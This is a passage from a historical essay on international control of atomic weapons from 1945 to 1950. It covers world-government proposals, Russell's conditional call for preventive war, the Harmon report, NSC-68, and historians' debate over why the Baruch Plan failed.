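In 1985 Baratta published an article titled *Was the Baruch Plan a Proposal of World Government?* Oppenheimer thought an effective plan had to be a proposal of world government, at least in the field of atomic energy. At a meeting with Baruch's team in mid-May 1946, Acheson said there were only two ways to go beyond the warning system that he and Lilienthal had proposed. These were a treaty binding every nation to go to war against a violator, which he thought meant little, and world government, which he thought meant nothing at all. He later explained that a government needs the acceptance of about 95 percent of its people and does not work if 20 percent refuse to go along, citing the British in Ireland, Palestine and India.

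| Power | American plan of 1946 | Einstein's federation of 1947 | Chicago draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic bombs | No state keeps any; only the Authority studies them | The federation holds them to deter an atomic attack | The world government alone may make arms above the militia limits |
| Armies | States keep them | The federation takes everything except local police | The Guardians command them; states keep small militias |
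| Choice of who decides | Governments appoint delegates | Voters elect representatives | Voters elect delegates, who choose the president and Council |
| Trade, money and migration | States | States | The world government |

The American plan would have transferred sovereignty over only one industry, atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused even that. Every state would have kept its army and the final decision about war, so by the federalists' standard the plan was still a treaty among sovereign states.

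Briggs's legal test leads to the same conclusion. He called a body a world state if it could set the limits of its own authority, however few powers it used, and an international government if its powers were granted and limited by a treaty. The Atomic Development Authority would have been an international government. Baruch's clause on the veto would not have made it a world state, because the clause would not have given the United Nations an army.

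The plan could therefore appeal to people who disagreed about world government. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Debate on World Government or Discussion of Atomic Energy Control* (1946) reported that both supporters and opponents of world government backed the American proposals. Some of the supporters hoped the proposals would lead to further steps later. Oppenheimer wrote that a commitment made in one field "can be extended to others". That prospect encouraged federalists but gave the Soviet government another reason to refuse.

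### A government without a community

Niebuhr thought the federalists had the order of events backward. In *World Community and World Government*, he wrote that "governments presuppose community and in turn perfect it" but cannot create it. He developed the argument in *The Illusion of World Government* (1949), observing that peoples had often united because they feared a common enemy, but never because they feared each other. The bomb had mainly made Americans and Russians fear each other.

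Hans Morgenthau, a political scientist at Chicago, came much closer to agreeing with the federalists. In *Politics among Nations* (1948) he called their argument that there could be no permanent peace without a world state "unanswerable". But he thought a world community had to come first and was a very long way off. In the meantime he recommended patient diplomacy.

The federalists' favorite reply was to cite the American Constitution of 1787, by which thirteen states turned a loose league into a federal government. They could also cite the constitutions of France (1946), Italy (1948) and West Germany (1949), which all provided for limits on national sovereignty for the sake of peace. Einstein thought fear of the bomb might push people into an international order they would otherwise never accept.

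These examples support Niebuhr's case more than the federalists'. The thirteen states had just fought a war on the same side, and their union still broke down in civil war in 1861. France and Italy made their offers conditional on reciprocity or equality, and an agreement on the bomb depended instead on the United States and the Soviet Union, which had much less in common and much more to lose. Niebuhr's objection is a strong reason to doubt that anyone could have founded a world state in the few years before the Soviet Union had a bomb, though it does not show that one is impossible.

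### The exchange with the Soviet scientists

Four of the Soviet Union's best-known scientists answered Einstein in *Doctor Einstein's Mistaken Notions* (Vavilov, Frumkin and colleagues, 1947). They argued that world government was a front for American monopolies, which wanted to get past other countries' sovereignty in search of markets, and that the elections Einstein proposed would be a sham in colonies and in countries under foreign control. Andrei Zhdanov, a senior Soviet official, had recently told a conference of communist parties that world government was a slogan "specially aimed at the Soviet Union", according to the World Socialist Movement's *Notes by the Way*.

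Einstein replied early in 1948. He accepted that foreign interventions and the German invasion had given the Soviet Union reasons to isolate itself, and he favored a socialist economy himself. But he denied that capitalism was the source of every war. He asked why people who hated anarchy in economic life defended it between states, and he considered avoiding general destruction more important than the quarrel between capitalism and socialism.

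This answered the charge about capitalism well, but it offered the Soviet government little security. The Chicago draft reserved nine of the 99 council seats for the Soviet region and nine for the American region, but the Soviet Union had few allies elsewhere and had already seen majorities vote against it at the United Nations.

Einstein expected the Soviet Union to refuse, and proposed that the other countries go ahead with a partial world government covering at least two-thirds of the world's major industrial and economic areas. It would welcome the Soviet Union at any time and admit Soviet observers to every session. He saw "great peril" in this and insisted that the government must never act as an alliance against outsiders. Stalin would probably have seen no difference, since the members would have pooled their armies and included the only country with atomic bombs. Finletter had already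 suggested going ahead without the Soviet Union if it declined to join, and Briggs objected that this meant two worlds instead of one. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell had been ready to go further. According to McMaster University (2019), he was already arguing in August 1945 for imposing a world government by force. Most organized federalists rejected force.

### The fear of a world tyranny

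A world government strong enough to disarm everyone could also oppress them. Briggs calculated that less than a quarter of the world's people lived under democratic governments, and saw no reason to assume that a world state would be a democracy. Anyone it oppressed would have nowhere to flee and no foreign power to help them.

Einstein admitted that he feared the tyranny of a world government. "But I fear still more the coming of another war", he wrote in 1945. He also argued that refusing a world government would not prevent tyranny, because the wars that followed would end with one power ruling the rest by force.

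Einstein's estimates make the comparison between atomic war and world tyranny less clear than he thought. He guessed that an atomic war might kill two-thirds of humanity but expected the survivors to rebuild civilization. He did not ask whether people could recover from a tyranny that controlled all the world's weapons. The minimal federation would have given its rulers fewer laws to abuse, and the Chicago draft would have given its citizens more courts and elections, but neither plan could guarantee that soldiers would obey the constitution.

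### The movement's support and its collapse

Many more Americans liked the idea than worked for it. In August 1946 Gallup asked whether the United Nations should become a world government with power to control the armed forces of all nations, including the United States. About 54 percent said yes and 24 percent said no. Gallup did not specify whether the Soviet Union would join or who would run the government, so the answers show sympathy more than a considered choice. Two older groups merged in February 1947 to form United World Federalists, which peaked in 1949 at 47,000 members, or about one American in 3,000. In 1950 the worldwide movement had 151,000 members in 22 countries.

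World government had some support in Congress. In 1949, 111 of the 435 House members, including John F. Kennedy, sponsored HCR-64, a resolution declaring that the fundamental objective of American foreign policy should be to develop the United Nations into a "world federation". The resolution was easy to sponsor because it only stated an opinion, with no draft constitution and no date. Committees held hearings in 1948, 1949 and 1950, but neither house passed the resolution.

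By then the federalists were divided over the Soviet Union. In October 1945 Senator J. William Fulbright and Owen Roberts, a former Supreme Court justice, had joined Einstein in calling for a "Federal Constitution of the World", according to Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*. Both men later backed a union of the Atlantic democracies instead. Roberts saw it as a stage on the way to world union, but it excluded the Soviet Union, the country the Americans most wanted to keep from getting the bomb. Einstein's first plan had relied on offering the Soviet Union the secret of the bomb, which was no longer an inducement after the Soviet test of August 1949.

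The Korean War, which began in June 1950, finished the movement as a political force. American troops fought under the UN flag against an army that Stalin supported, and few members of Congress wanted to discuss sharing a government with the Soviet Union. United World Federalists tried and failed that year to amend the American Constitution so that the country could give up some of its sovereignty. The war also ended a plan by Henry Usborne, a British member of Parliament, to bypass governments by holding unofficial elections to a world constitutional convention in Geneva in December.

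## Preventive war and the atomic ultimatum

Most federalists wanted nations to join a world government by consent. A smaller group, including Russell, wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly to keep the Soviet Union from ever getting the bomb. Some proposed giving the Soviet government an ultimatum to accept international control or face war. Others wanted American planes to destroy the Soviet atomic plants. The most extreme proposal was to start a general war while only the United States had atomic bombs.

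Each of these would have been a preventive war if it had led to fighting. Preemption, by contrast, means striking first against an imminent attack, and nobody in this debate claimed that a Soviet attack was days away.

The idea had respectable supporters. In *A Wasting Asset* (1988), the historian Marc Trachtenberg found it surprisingly widespread among American officers and officials from 1945 to 1954. In April 1948 Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador in London that the West should order the Soviets out of Berlin and eastern Germany and threaten to raze their cities if they stayed.

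### Russell's ultimatum

Russell was a socialist who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War, but he had supported the war against Hitler. He believed that two hostile powers with atomic bombs would eventually fight, and that civilization might not survive. He also thought Stalin's ambitions resembled Hitler's, and he regretted having favored appeasement in the 1930s.

Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, examines more than a dozen public statements on war with the Soviet Union that Russell made between 1945 and 1948. In one of the earliest, an October 1945 magazine article, Russell proposed a US-led confederation that the Soviet Union could join. If it refused after time to think, he considered war justified provided that peaceful persuasion had failed, the confederation was democratic and could win without exhausting itself, and its purpose was a system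 in which wars were less likely. He added that a pretext for war "would not be difficult to find".

The confederation would have taken away only its members' right to arm and make war, so the Soviet Union could have kept its socialism. In a 1947 speech, Russell called it "highly probable" that the Soviet government would give way if the rest of the world insisted on international control "to the point of going to war".

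The ultimatum had a lot to recommend it if Russell was right. A successful threat would end the arms race before the Soviet Union had a bomb, without killing anyone. If the Soviets refused and war followed, only one side would have atomic weapons, and Russell thought the war might be short. He compared both outcomes with the later war between two atomic powers that he expected if nobody acted.

George Kennan, the American diplomat who proposed containing Soviet expansion, gave the best reason to doubt that the threat would work. He wrote in 1947 that the Soviet government cared about its prestige, so "tactless and threatening gestures" could leave it unable to yield even when yielding was sensible. Blitz criticizes Russell in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* for never answering this argument. Kennan's warning applied especially to an ultimatum about the bomb,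 because Stalin would have had to admit foreign inspectors publicly, on the orders of an atomic power.

### What Russell meant and what he later denied

During 1948, Russell lost confidence that the threat would work. In March, after communists seized power in Czechoslovakia, he again recommended an ultimatum but offered "no opinion" on whether the Soviets would comply. In May he wrote privately to Walter Marseille, an American psychiatrist, that he did not think they would yield without war. He expected such a war to leave Western Europe "lost to civilization for centuries" but still thought it would be worthwhile.

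In a talk at Westminster School in London on 20 November, Russell recommended strengthening the Western alliance so that the Soviets would see they could not win a war. Asked afterwards about Britain's chances in another war, he answered that there were three alternatives if Soviet aggression continued: war before the Soviets had the bomb, war after they had it, or submission. He dismissed submission and said that, to him, the choice between the two wars was clear. Newspapers reported that he had called for an atomic war, and he replied within days that he had not urged an immediate one.

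Perkins classifies these statements by whether Russell's call for war was conditional on a Soviet refusal and whether he expected a refusal. He finds that Russell's public position from 1945 to 1947 was conditional and optimistic that the Soviets would agree. The letter to Marseille was also conditional, but in it Russell expected them to refuse. Perkins finds no statement in which Russell called for war unconditionally, but he counts the conditional calls as forms of preventive war.

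Blitz rejects that label. He argues that Russell threatened war as a means of preventing it, much as a police officer might threaten a suspect with the death penalty to get a confession. For contrast, he cites the mathematician John von Neumann, who advocated war unconditionally and reportedly said, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Unlike von Neumann, Russell named a Soviet concession that would have satisfied him.

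The label "preventive war" matters less than it seems to. Perkins later wrote that he did not really care whether people used it for Russell's policy, so long as they understood that Russell wanted the West to fight if the Soviets refused. The two scholars still disagreed about whether Russell's expectation that the Soviets would comply made his policy less immoral, an issue that Blitz lists in *Reply to Ray Perkins on Russell's Conditional Threat of War*. Perkins has the better argument, because someone who recommends a threat expecting it to fail is choosing war, while someone who expects it to work is taking a gamble. The comparison with the police officer also leaves out what happens after a refusal. Russell told a BBC interviewer in 1959 that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

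The Marseille letter probably expressed what Russell thought that spring. Blitz attributes its tone to the Soviet blockade of Berlin, but the full blockade began in late June, weeks after Russell wrote the letter, although Soviet officials had already been interfering with Western trains.

Russell's later accounts are hard to reconcile. In 1951 he admitted in print that he had once hoped threats might induce the Soviets to accept the Baruch Plan. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". In the 1959 interview he said it was "entirely true" that he had advocated preventive war, and soon afterwards he explained that he had forgotten ever holding such a view. He also dictated a statement falsely claiming that he had urged the threat only in private.

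Perkins defends Russell's 1953 denial as accurate if "preventive war" meant an unprovoked attack with no conditions. He does not believe Russell had forgotten a policy he had described in public two years earlier. He suspects that Russell, by then a leader of the movement against nuclear weapons, wanted to distract from the Marseille letter. Blitz thinks years of hostile questions wore Russell down until he misdescribed his own record. Neither can prove a motive. Russell's reputation for belligerence outlasted the monopoly. In November 1950, according to Bone, the Cambridge University Labour Club voted 28 to 8 to condemn his "recent statements" on the desirability of preventive war.

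### Destroying the Soviet atomic plants

Groves considered a narrower use of force in a memorandum of early 1946, which the State Department later printed in *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy*. He reasoned that a coldly realistic United States would let only firm, fully trusted allies make atomic weapons. If any other country tried, the United States would destroy its plants before they became a threat. He did not set out a plan of attack.

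In 1947 a board of scientists and officers proposed writing this idea into law. The board, led by Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had evaluated the Bikini tests for the Joint Chiefs. It recommended that Congress redefine aggression to include some preparations for atomic war, so that the president could strike before an enemy did. Baruch's delegation had suggested a similar definition for the control treaty, but the Compton board would have let the United States alone judge what counted as aggression.

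According to Trachtenberg, the New York Times science reporter William Laurence proposed in 1948 that the United States demand Soviet atomic disarmament and, if the Soviets refused, destroy their atomic plants before they could make a bomb. Laurence accepted that this might mean war. The military commentator George Fielding Eliot also took up the idea of an ultimatum in *If Russia Strikes* (1949).

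Bombing Soviet atomic plants would have directly attacked what made the Soviet Union dangerous. It would probably have killed far fewer people than bombing cities, and the United States would not have had to occupy or govern anyone. But American planners did not know where the plants were. In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon reported in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) that they had too little confirmed knowledge to assign a target to any of the bombs reserved for Soviet atomic installations. They also found no evidence that bombs aimed at Soviet cities would happen to destroy much of the atomic program. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb three months later.

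Even with a complete list of targets, the United States could not have counted on the war staying small. The Soviet army could have answered by marching into Western Europe. The Soviets could also have rebuilt the plants, probably in better hiding places, and the Americans would then have had to bomb them again or fight a general war.

### War for a permanent monopoly

James Burnham, a philosopher at New York University and a former follower of Leon Trotsky, thought the United States was already at war with the Soviet Union. In *The Struggle for the World* (1947) he dated the war's beginning to April 1944, when Greek forces under communist influence mutinied in Egypt. He could therefore deny that he wanted to start a war and argue that Americans should recognize the one they were in and win it while they alone had the bomb.

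Burnham made the starkest argument for seeking security through an atomic monopoly. He held that civilization could survive atomic weapons only if one power had an absolute monopoly of them, and that only a world empire could enforce it. He did not believe that nations could form a world government by consent in time, which left the United States and the Soviet Union as the only candidates to build such an empire. He wanted the United States to unite with Britain, take the offensive against communism everywhere and accept the risk of full-scale war.

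Burnham argued that the bomb should have a single holder to prevent a catastrophic war, and he was prepared to risk a war to bring this about. His case depended on that war being much smaller than the one it prevented.

### When a shrinking lead makes war pay

The political scientists James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), later worked out the logic behind such proposals. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how it works.

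Suppose two states divide something worth 1 in each of two periods, and one of them has the bomb in the first period. If that state fights and wins, it takes everything in both periods, for a total of 2. If it loses, it gets nothing. War reduces its payoff by 0.1 either way, so if *p* is its probability of winning, its expected payoff from war is 2*p* − 0.1.

Peace is worth at most 1.5 to the same state. In the first period its rival can concede at most the whole stake, which is worth 1. By the second period the rival also has the bomb and insists on an equal share, which leaves the state 0.5.

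War and peace return the same amount when the chance of winning is 80 percent. War is better than peace at 90 percent, where it returns 1.7, and worse at 70 percent, where it returns 1.3.

To avoid being attacked, the rival might promise to keep accepting less than half after it gets the bomb. But once it has the bomb, nothing forces it to keep the promise. Fearon and Powell call this a commitment problem, and it can lead to war even when both sides are rational and know the odds. International control would have avoided the problem, because a country that cannot build the bomb cannot use one to demand a larger share.

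The same calculation shows that an ultimatum could not make up for a weak case for war. The Soviet government would have had reason to give in only if it believed the United States would fight after a refusal. In the example, the United States gains from fighting only if its chance of winning is above 80 percent. Below that, the threat is a bluff, and a rival who knows the odds can safely ignore it.

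The example assumes that one war settles the matter for good, that the future counts as much as the present, and that the rival is certain to catch up. It also assumes that war brings only small losses. If those losses rise from 0.1 to 0.5, even certain victory returns just 1.5, no more than peace does.

The other important number is the value of the future after the rival has the bomb. The example sets it at 0.5, which assumes that two armed powers live side by side. Russell expected them to fight an atomic war. If such a war would make the second period worth nothing, peace is worth only 1, and war is the better choice whenever the chance of winning is above 55 percent. Much of the disagreement about preventive war was about whether two armed powers would fight.

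### Few bombs and few bombers

The people who publicly debated preventive war did not know how many bombs the United States had. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the Atomic Energy Act, asked in a 1949 speech whether the number was five, fifty or five hundred. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), he said that only the atomic energy commissioners, high-ranking officers and a few others knew. Secrecy may have made American threats more impressive, but it also let writers such as Russell promise a short war without checking whether the country could fight one.

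The military planned for far more bombs than the country could make. In September 1945 the Army Air Forces wanted at least 123 bombs and ideally 466, when the country had material for one or two. Groves replied that the number was excessive, in an exchange preserved as *Atomic Bomb Production* (Groves and Norstad, 1945).

| Date | Bombs in stock | What planners wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 1945 | Material for one or two | 123 to 466 bombs, the Army Air Forces' request |
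| July 1946 | 9 | No settled figure |
| July 1947 | 13 | 34 bombs on 24 cities, in the plan called Broiler, drawn up later that year |
| July 1948 | 50 | 50 bombs on 20 cities, in the air plan called Harrow |
| Mid-1949 | About 170 | 133 bombs on 70 cities, in the plan called Trojan |

The stockpile figures for 1946 to 1948 come from the historian David Alan Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), and the 1949 figure comes from numbers the government released later. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, gives lower estimates of perhaps seven bombs in mid-1947, about 25 in mid-1948 and some 50 in mid-1949. If those estimates are right, the United States could not have carried out Trojan at any time during the monopoly.

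Even fewer bombs were ready to use. When the new Atomic Energy Commission reported to Truman in April 1947 on the stock it had taken over from the Army, it probably had parts for about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. Each bomb weighed more than five tons. Weapons and Warfare says a trained crew needed almost a day to put one together, while Rosenberg says it took 39 men more than two days. The United States began building its first mass-produced bomb only in March 1949, according to Norris, Cochran and Arkin.

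The United States also had a shortage of suitable aircraft. The military had 46 B-29s modified to carry atomic bombs during and just after the war, and then 19 more, according to a page on the wiki site Fandom. Rosenberg counts only about 30 in service at the start of 1948, all in a single unit in New Mexico. The B-29 could not reach most Soviet targets from the United States and return, so it needed bases in Britain, the Middle East or the Pacific. Moving the planes and bomb crews there first would have made a surprise attack difficult.

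The crews were also out of practice. In January 1949 General Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, sent his bombers on a mock attack against Dayton, Ohio. He later recalled that not one plane completed the mission as planned. Dayton was familiar and undefended, whereas in a real attack the crews would have faced the Soviet air force, often with old maps of their targets.

Western intelligence estimated that the Soviet army had about 175 divisions. In *Stalin's Postwar Army Reappraised* (1982), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued that many of these were far below strength and that the Soviet threat to Western Europe was much smaller than it had seemed. American planners, who did not have his evidence, thought the Soviets might overrun Western Europe, most of Italy, Scandinavia and much of the Middle East in about 90 days.

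### The Harmon report

In October 1948 Forrestal, by then secretary of defense, asked the Joint Chiefs to evaluate what the planned atomic offensive would do to the Soviet Union. They gave the job to Harmon's committee, which had two members each from the Army, Navy and Air Force. The services were competing for money, and the Navy especially doubted the Air Force's claims for strategic bombing. A joint finding therefore carried more weight than an estimate from any one service.

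The committee studied the first phase of Trojan, in which American planes would attack 70 urban areas in about 30 days. It assumed that every bomb would arrive and left the question of how many planes would get through to another study.

Harmon and colleagues concluded that the attack would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, though not permanently. It could kill up to 2.7 million people and injure another four million. It would probably destroy close to half the country's steelmaking capacity and most of its oil refining, including nearly all its production of high-grade aviation fuel. The Soviet armed forces would gradually run short of fuel, aircraft and other equipment.

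But the attack would neither make the Soviet Union surrender nor seriously weaken its leaders' control. For most Soviet citizens, it would confirm their government's propaganda about foreign powers and make them more willing to fight. The Soviet army's ability to advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East "would not be seriously impaired". The committee also expected the Soviets to retaliate with whatever weapons of mass destruction they had.

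Experience from the previous war supports these conclusions. The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people between 1941 and 1945, ten times the committee's estimate for Trojan, and had kept fighting while Germany occupied much of its industrial territory. The committee noted that Germany had increased its war production under heavy bombing until 1944. It thought the Soviets would recover less efficiently than the Germans had, but was impressed by how fast the Soviets had rebuilt their railways.

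The estimates also shrink quickly if some of the bombs do not arrive:

| Share of bombs delivered | Urban area with at least light damage | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 percent | 165 square miles | 750,000 |
| 50 percent | 325 square miles | 1.5 million |
| 75 percent | 490 square miles | 2.25 million |
| 100 percent | 650 square miles | 3 million |

The committee rounded the figures in this table, which is why the last one is higher than 2.7 million. It thought its method might be far off for a few bombs on a few cities, but that the errors should largely cancel out in an attack this large. It also admitted that its percentages for particular industries looked more precise than they could be, given the many unknowns. The Joint Chiefs accepted most of its conclusions but thought nobody could firmly estimate the psychological effects.

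Harmon and colleagues called the bomb the only means of rapidly inflicting serious damage on the Soviet capacity for war, and they favored using it early if war came. A country already at war can value a weapon that weakens the enemy and saves some of its own soldiers. But preventive war needed a weapon that would disarm the Soviet Union, and the report gave no reason to think the United States had one. The United States would still have had to rebuild its army, liberate Western Europe and probably invade the Soviet Union. It might have won in the end, but not as easily as the argument for preventive war required.

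Perkins, relying on *To Win a Nuclear War* (1987) by Michio Kaku and Daniel Axelrod, describes Broiler and Trojan as plans for unprovoked surprise attacks. But the Harmon report describes Trojan as a basis for operations after Soviet aggression had forced a war on the United States. Trojan was not written as a proposal to start a war, though it might still have been used for a first strike, since the targets would have been the same.

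### Why the United States held back

*War for Peace* (1990), by the historians Russell Buhite and William Christopher Hamel, and *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), by the political scientist George Quester, ask why the United States did not use its nuclear advantage. Proposed explanations include moral objections, war-weariness, the small arsenal and overconfidence in the American lead.

Truman had moral doubts about the bomb, but they applied much more strongly to starting a war than to winning one. In the spring of 1948 he ordered a war plan that did not use atomic bombs, although Forrestal stopped work on it during the Berlin crisis. In July Truman told his advisers that the bomb "isn't a military weapon", because it killed women, children and unarmed people. In September he told Forrestal that he prayed he would never have to decide to use the bomb again, but that he would do so if necessary.

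War-weariness limited what the country could do. Americans had demanded that their troops come home, and Congress had cut military spending. The public would probably have rallied after a Soviet attack, but starting another world war so soon after the last, against a recent ally that had not attacked, would have been much harder to justify to them. Western Europeans would have had even more reason to object, since the Soviet army would have occupied their countries while the Americans were mobilizing.

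Overconfidence removed the urgency from the question of preventive war. In 1948, Truman's intelligence service did not expect a Soviet bomb until 1953, so he could put off a terrible decision without seeming to give anything up. But this cannot fully explain why the United States did not attack, because it did not attack after September 1949 either, when it had well over a hundred bombs and the Soviet Union had hardly any.

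The weak arsenal explains more of the restraint. In the first years the United States had too few bombs, and by the time it had enough for the Trojan war plan, the Harmon report had found that dropping all of them would not bring a quick victory. That finding still held after the Soviet test, so the practical obstacles lasted throughout the monopoly, and it is impossible to say how much of the restraint was moral. The episode is good evidence that an atomic monopoly did not make preventive war easy. But because Truman never had an easy way to disarm the Soviet Union, his restraint is weak evidence that a sole holder of the bomb can be trusted when force would be easy.

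### The rejection in NSC-68

The Soviet test made the question more urgent, because the American advantage would now shrink every year. In April 1950 a group of State and Defense Department officials led by Paul Nitze completed NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy. It called for a large military buildup and considered preventive war as one of the alternatives.

NSC-68 rejected preventive war for practical reasons much like Harmon's. It judged that American atomic attacks alone would not force the Soviet government to surrender, and that Soviet forces could still dominate most or all of Europe and Asia. It also objected on moral and political grounds, in a passage Blitz quotes. A surprise attack would be "repugnant to many Americans", and the shock of being responsible for it would be "morally corrosive". Many people at home, and more in Western Europe, would doubt that the war was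 just. Victory would bring the United States little closer to winning the conflict of ideas, and a satisfactory international order would be hard to build.

The last point was a serious objection to Russell and Burnham, who both expected a war to end in a durable world order. A victorious United States would have had to govern or supervise a large hostile population, and its allies would have blamed it for the destruction of their countries.

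NSC-68 allowed for preemption. It called for American forces to strike as soon as the Soviets attacked and, if possible, before the Soviet blow landed. Preemption required reliable warning of an attack, a much stricter condition than the belief that a rival will be dangerous some day.

Some officials continued to advocate preventive war. In August 1950 Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a Boston speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The administration disowned the speech. A few days later the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases in a week if given the order. Truman said in a national broadcast on 1 September that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

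## Whether both governments could have accepted any plan

Neither government came close to accepting the other's 1946 plan, but both might have accepted a different one. That depends partly on whether Stalin and Truman would have given up the bomb on any terms. It also depends on whether two willing governments could have found terms that were safe for both, since any plan required a transition period and foreign inspectors.

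### Historians on who was unwilling

Holloway sees Moscow as the main obstacle, as do Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008). They hold that Stalin had decided to have his own bomb and was unlikely to accept any plan that stopped him. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, who draw on their work, Stalin did not seem to fear the bomb's destructive power or an arms race. He thought he could catch up or compensate with a larger army, and he valued scientific exchange as a way to extract American knowledge.

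Barton Bernstein, in *The Quest for Security* (1974), and Larry Gerber, in *The Baruch Plan and the Origins of the Cold War* (1982), put more of the blame on the American terms. The United States would have kept its bombs until late in the transition, while the Soviet Union would have had to open itself to inspection at the start. Shane Maddock went further in *Nuclear Apartheid* (2010), treating Baruch's plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy". That is hard to reconcile with Baruch's belief that the United States could get the plan on its own terms by insisting, because a ploy implies that he hoped the Soviets would refuse.

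The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Bernstein concluded that neither government would take the risks that the other required, and he did not claim that Stalin would have accepted a better offer. A critic of the American terms can therefore accept Holloway's account of Stalin and still fault the United States for never making an offer that would have tested it.

### What Stalin decided and what his advisers told him

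On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put Lavrentii Beria, his security chief, in charge of a crash program to build a bomb. On 25 January 1946, the day after the General Assembly created the UNAEC, Stalin told Kurchatov to stop thinking small and work "on a Russian scale". The historian Vladislav Zubok estimates that the Soviet program cost more than the American one.

These orders show how much Stalin wanted a bomb, but they do not prove that he would never have traded it away. The United States also kept making bombs while offering to give them up. A government without a bomb had even more reason to keep working on one in case the talks failed, and an advanced program would have given it something to bargain with.

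The best evidence on how Stalin handled the talks is his correspondence with Molotov in the autumn of 1946, which Holloway discusses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, wrote to Molotov and Beria that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense". He thought its position was weak because it seemed to oppose any verification, and he urged it to be more active.

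Stalin soon moved in that direction. On 28 October he told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 7 November Molotov cabled that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals because they left out control, and suggested adding permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council. Stalin agreed two days later, commenting only that inspection of atomic energy should be separate from inspection of other arms, because only atomic inspection would be permanent.

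The Spectator's *Towards Atomic Control* (1946) noted that a Soviet representative had signed the UNAEC scientists' report on whether control was feasible, and took this as the first sign that Soviet policy might be softening.

The cables support a less hopeful reading. Skobeltsyn and Molotov both argued that the Soviet position looked bad, which is a reason to change a delegation's public statements, but neither argued that inspectors would make the Soviet Union safer. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Skobeltsyn thought any international control body would probably be American in practice. Holloway infers that Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, and so needed a reasonable alternative to Baruch's plan. But Stalin would probably have approved the same cables if he had been slowly moving toward an agreement, so they do not establish what he wanted.

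Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". Gromyko had led the Soviet side of the talks, which makes him an important witness, but he was speaking forty years afterward, when the Soviet Union was a nuclear superpower. He added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. If that expectation was one of Stalin's reasons for refusing, an American offer to disarm early might have changed his mind. The Wilson Center documents contain no sign that anyone in Moscow expected such an offer.

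### What American officials wanted from the talks

Many American officials were lukewarm about international control because they valued the bomb and expected the monopoly to last. Zaidi and Dafoe find that support from people such as Stimson and Byrnes changed with how flexible they thought the Soviets were and how much progress they thought the United States was making on the weapon.

Truman had also promised the public that he would seek an agreement, so a failure would reflect badly on his administration. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, this was one reason Baruch and other officials wanted to ensure that the Soviet Union was blamed if the talks broke down. It helps explain why Baruch pressed for a vote in December 1946, just after Gromyko had accepted majority decisions for some of the control body's work. A lopsided vote put the Soviet refusal on the record, while further talks might have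 made that refusal less clear.

A delegation can plan for a refusal without wanting one, since any delegation that expects to fail will think about who gets blamed. But by the second half of 1946 both governments were using the talks to win over public opinion, and neither had much incentive to find out whether the other would accept a more modest plan.

### Several sufficient causes and only one case

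Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. They point to the difficulty of designing a safe transition, weak support in both governments, and quarrels over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran. They doubt that better-informed policymaking would have made much difference, and think agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as a Soviet Union content with junior status or two powers of equal strength. They also cite Zubok's speculation that if Stalin had died in the fall of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

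The failure of a single attempt cannot show whether agreement was impossible or only unlikely, because a plan with a one-in-five chance of success would also usually have failed. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that one big shock could have changed the outcome, so they advise readers to learn more from how people reasoned and reacted along the way than from the final result.

The causes of the failure also reinforced one another. The American monopoly gave Stalin a reason to build a bomb quickly, and Soviet conduct in Eastern Europe and Iran gave Americans a reason to keep theirs. Removing one cause in the summer of 1946 would have left the others in place, but removing it two years earlier might have kept some of them from developing. The argument that failure was certain is therefore much stronger for Baruch's plan than for an approach to Moscow before Hiroshima.

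### The direct approach that nobody made

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on international control. In his memorandum to Roosevelt, he predicted an arms race and called for a complete exchange of information, cooperation among scientists and some guarantee of common security. The memorandum did not explain how anyone would verify an agreement or in what order states would carry out its terms.

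Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing that he had made a good impression, but he was seen mainly as a possible security risk. In their secret agreement on Tube Alloys that September, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea of telling the world about the project and called for inquiries into Bohr's activities. Bush had similar ideas to Bohr's. In his wartime *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (Atomic Archive), he wrote that complete scientific exchange would reduce the danger of a secret race, and that an agreement among all countries was worth exploring.

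Stimson came to the idea later, after giving up his hope of using the bomb to change the Soviet system. In July 1945 he was still advising Truman to go slowly on any disclosure. By September he wanted to approach Moscow directly, after consulting Britain. He wrote that the Soviets would be more likely to respond sincerely to a direct offer than to one made as part of "a general international scheme" or after a series of threats. He suggested that the United States stop making bombs and set aside those it had, if the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop work too and no country used a bomb without the consent of all three. Patterson told Truman that he was in "thorough agreement".

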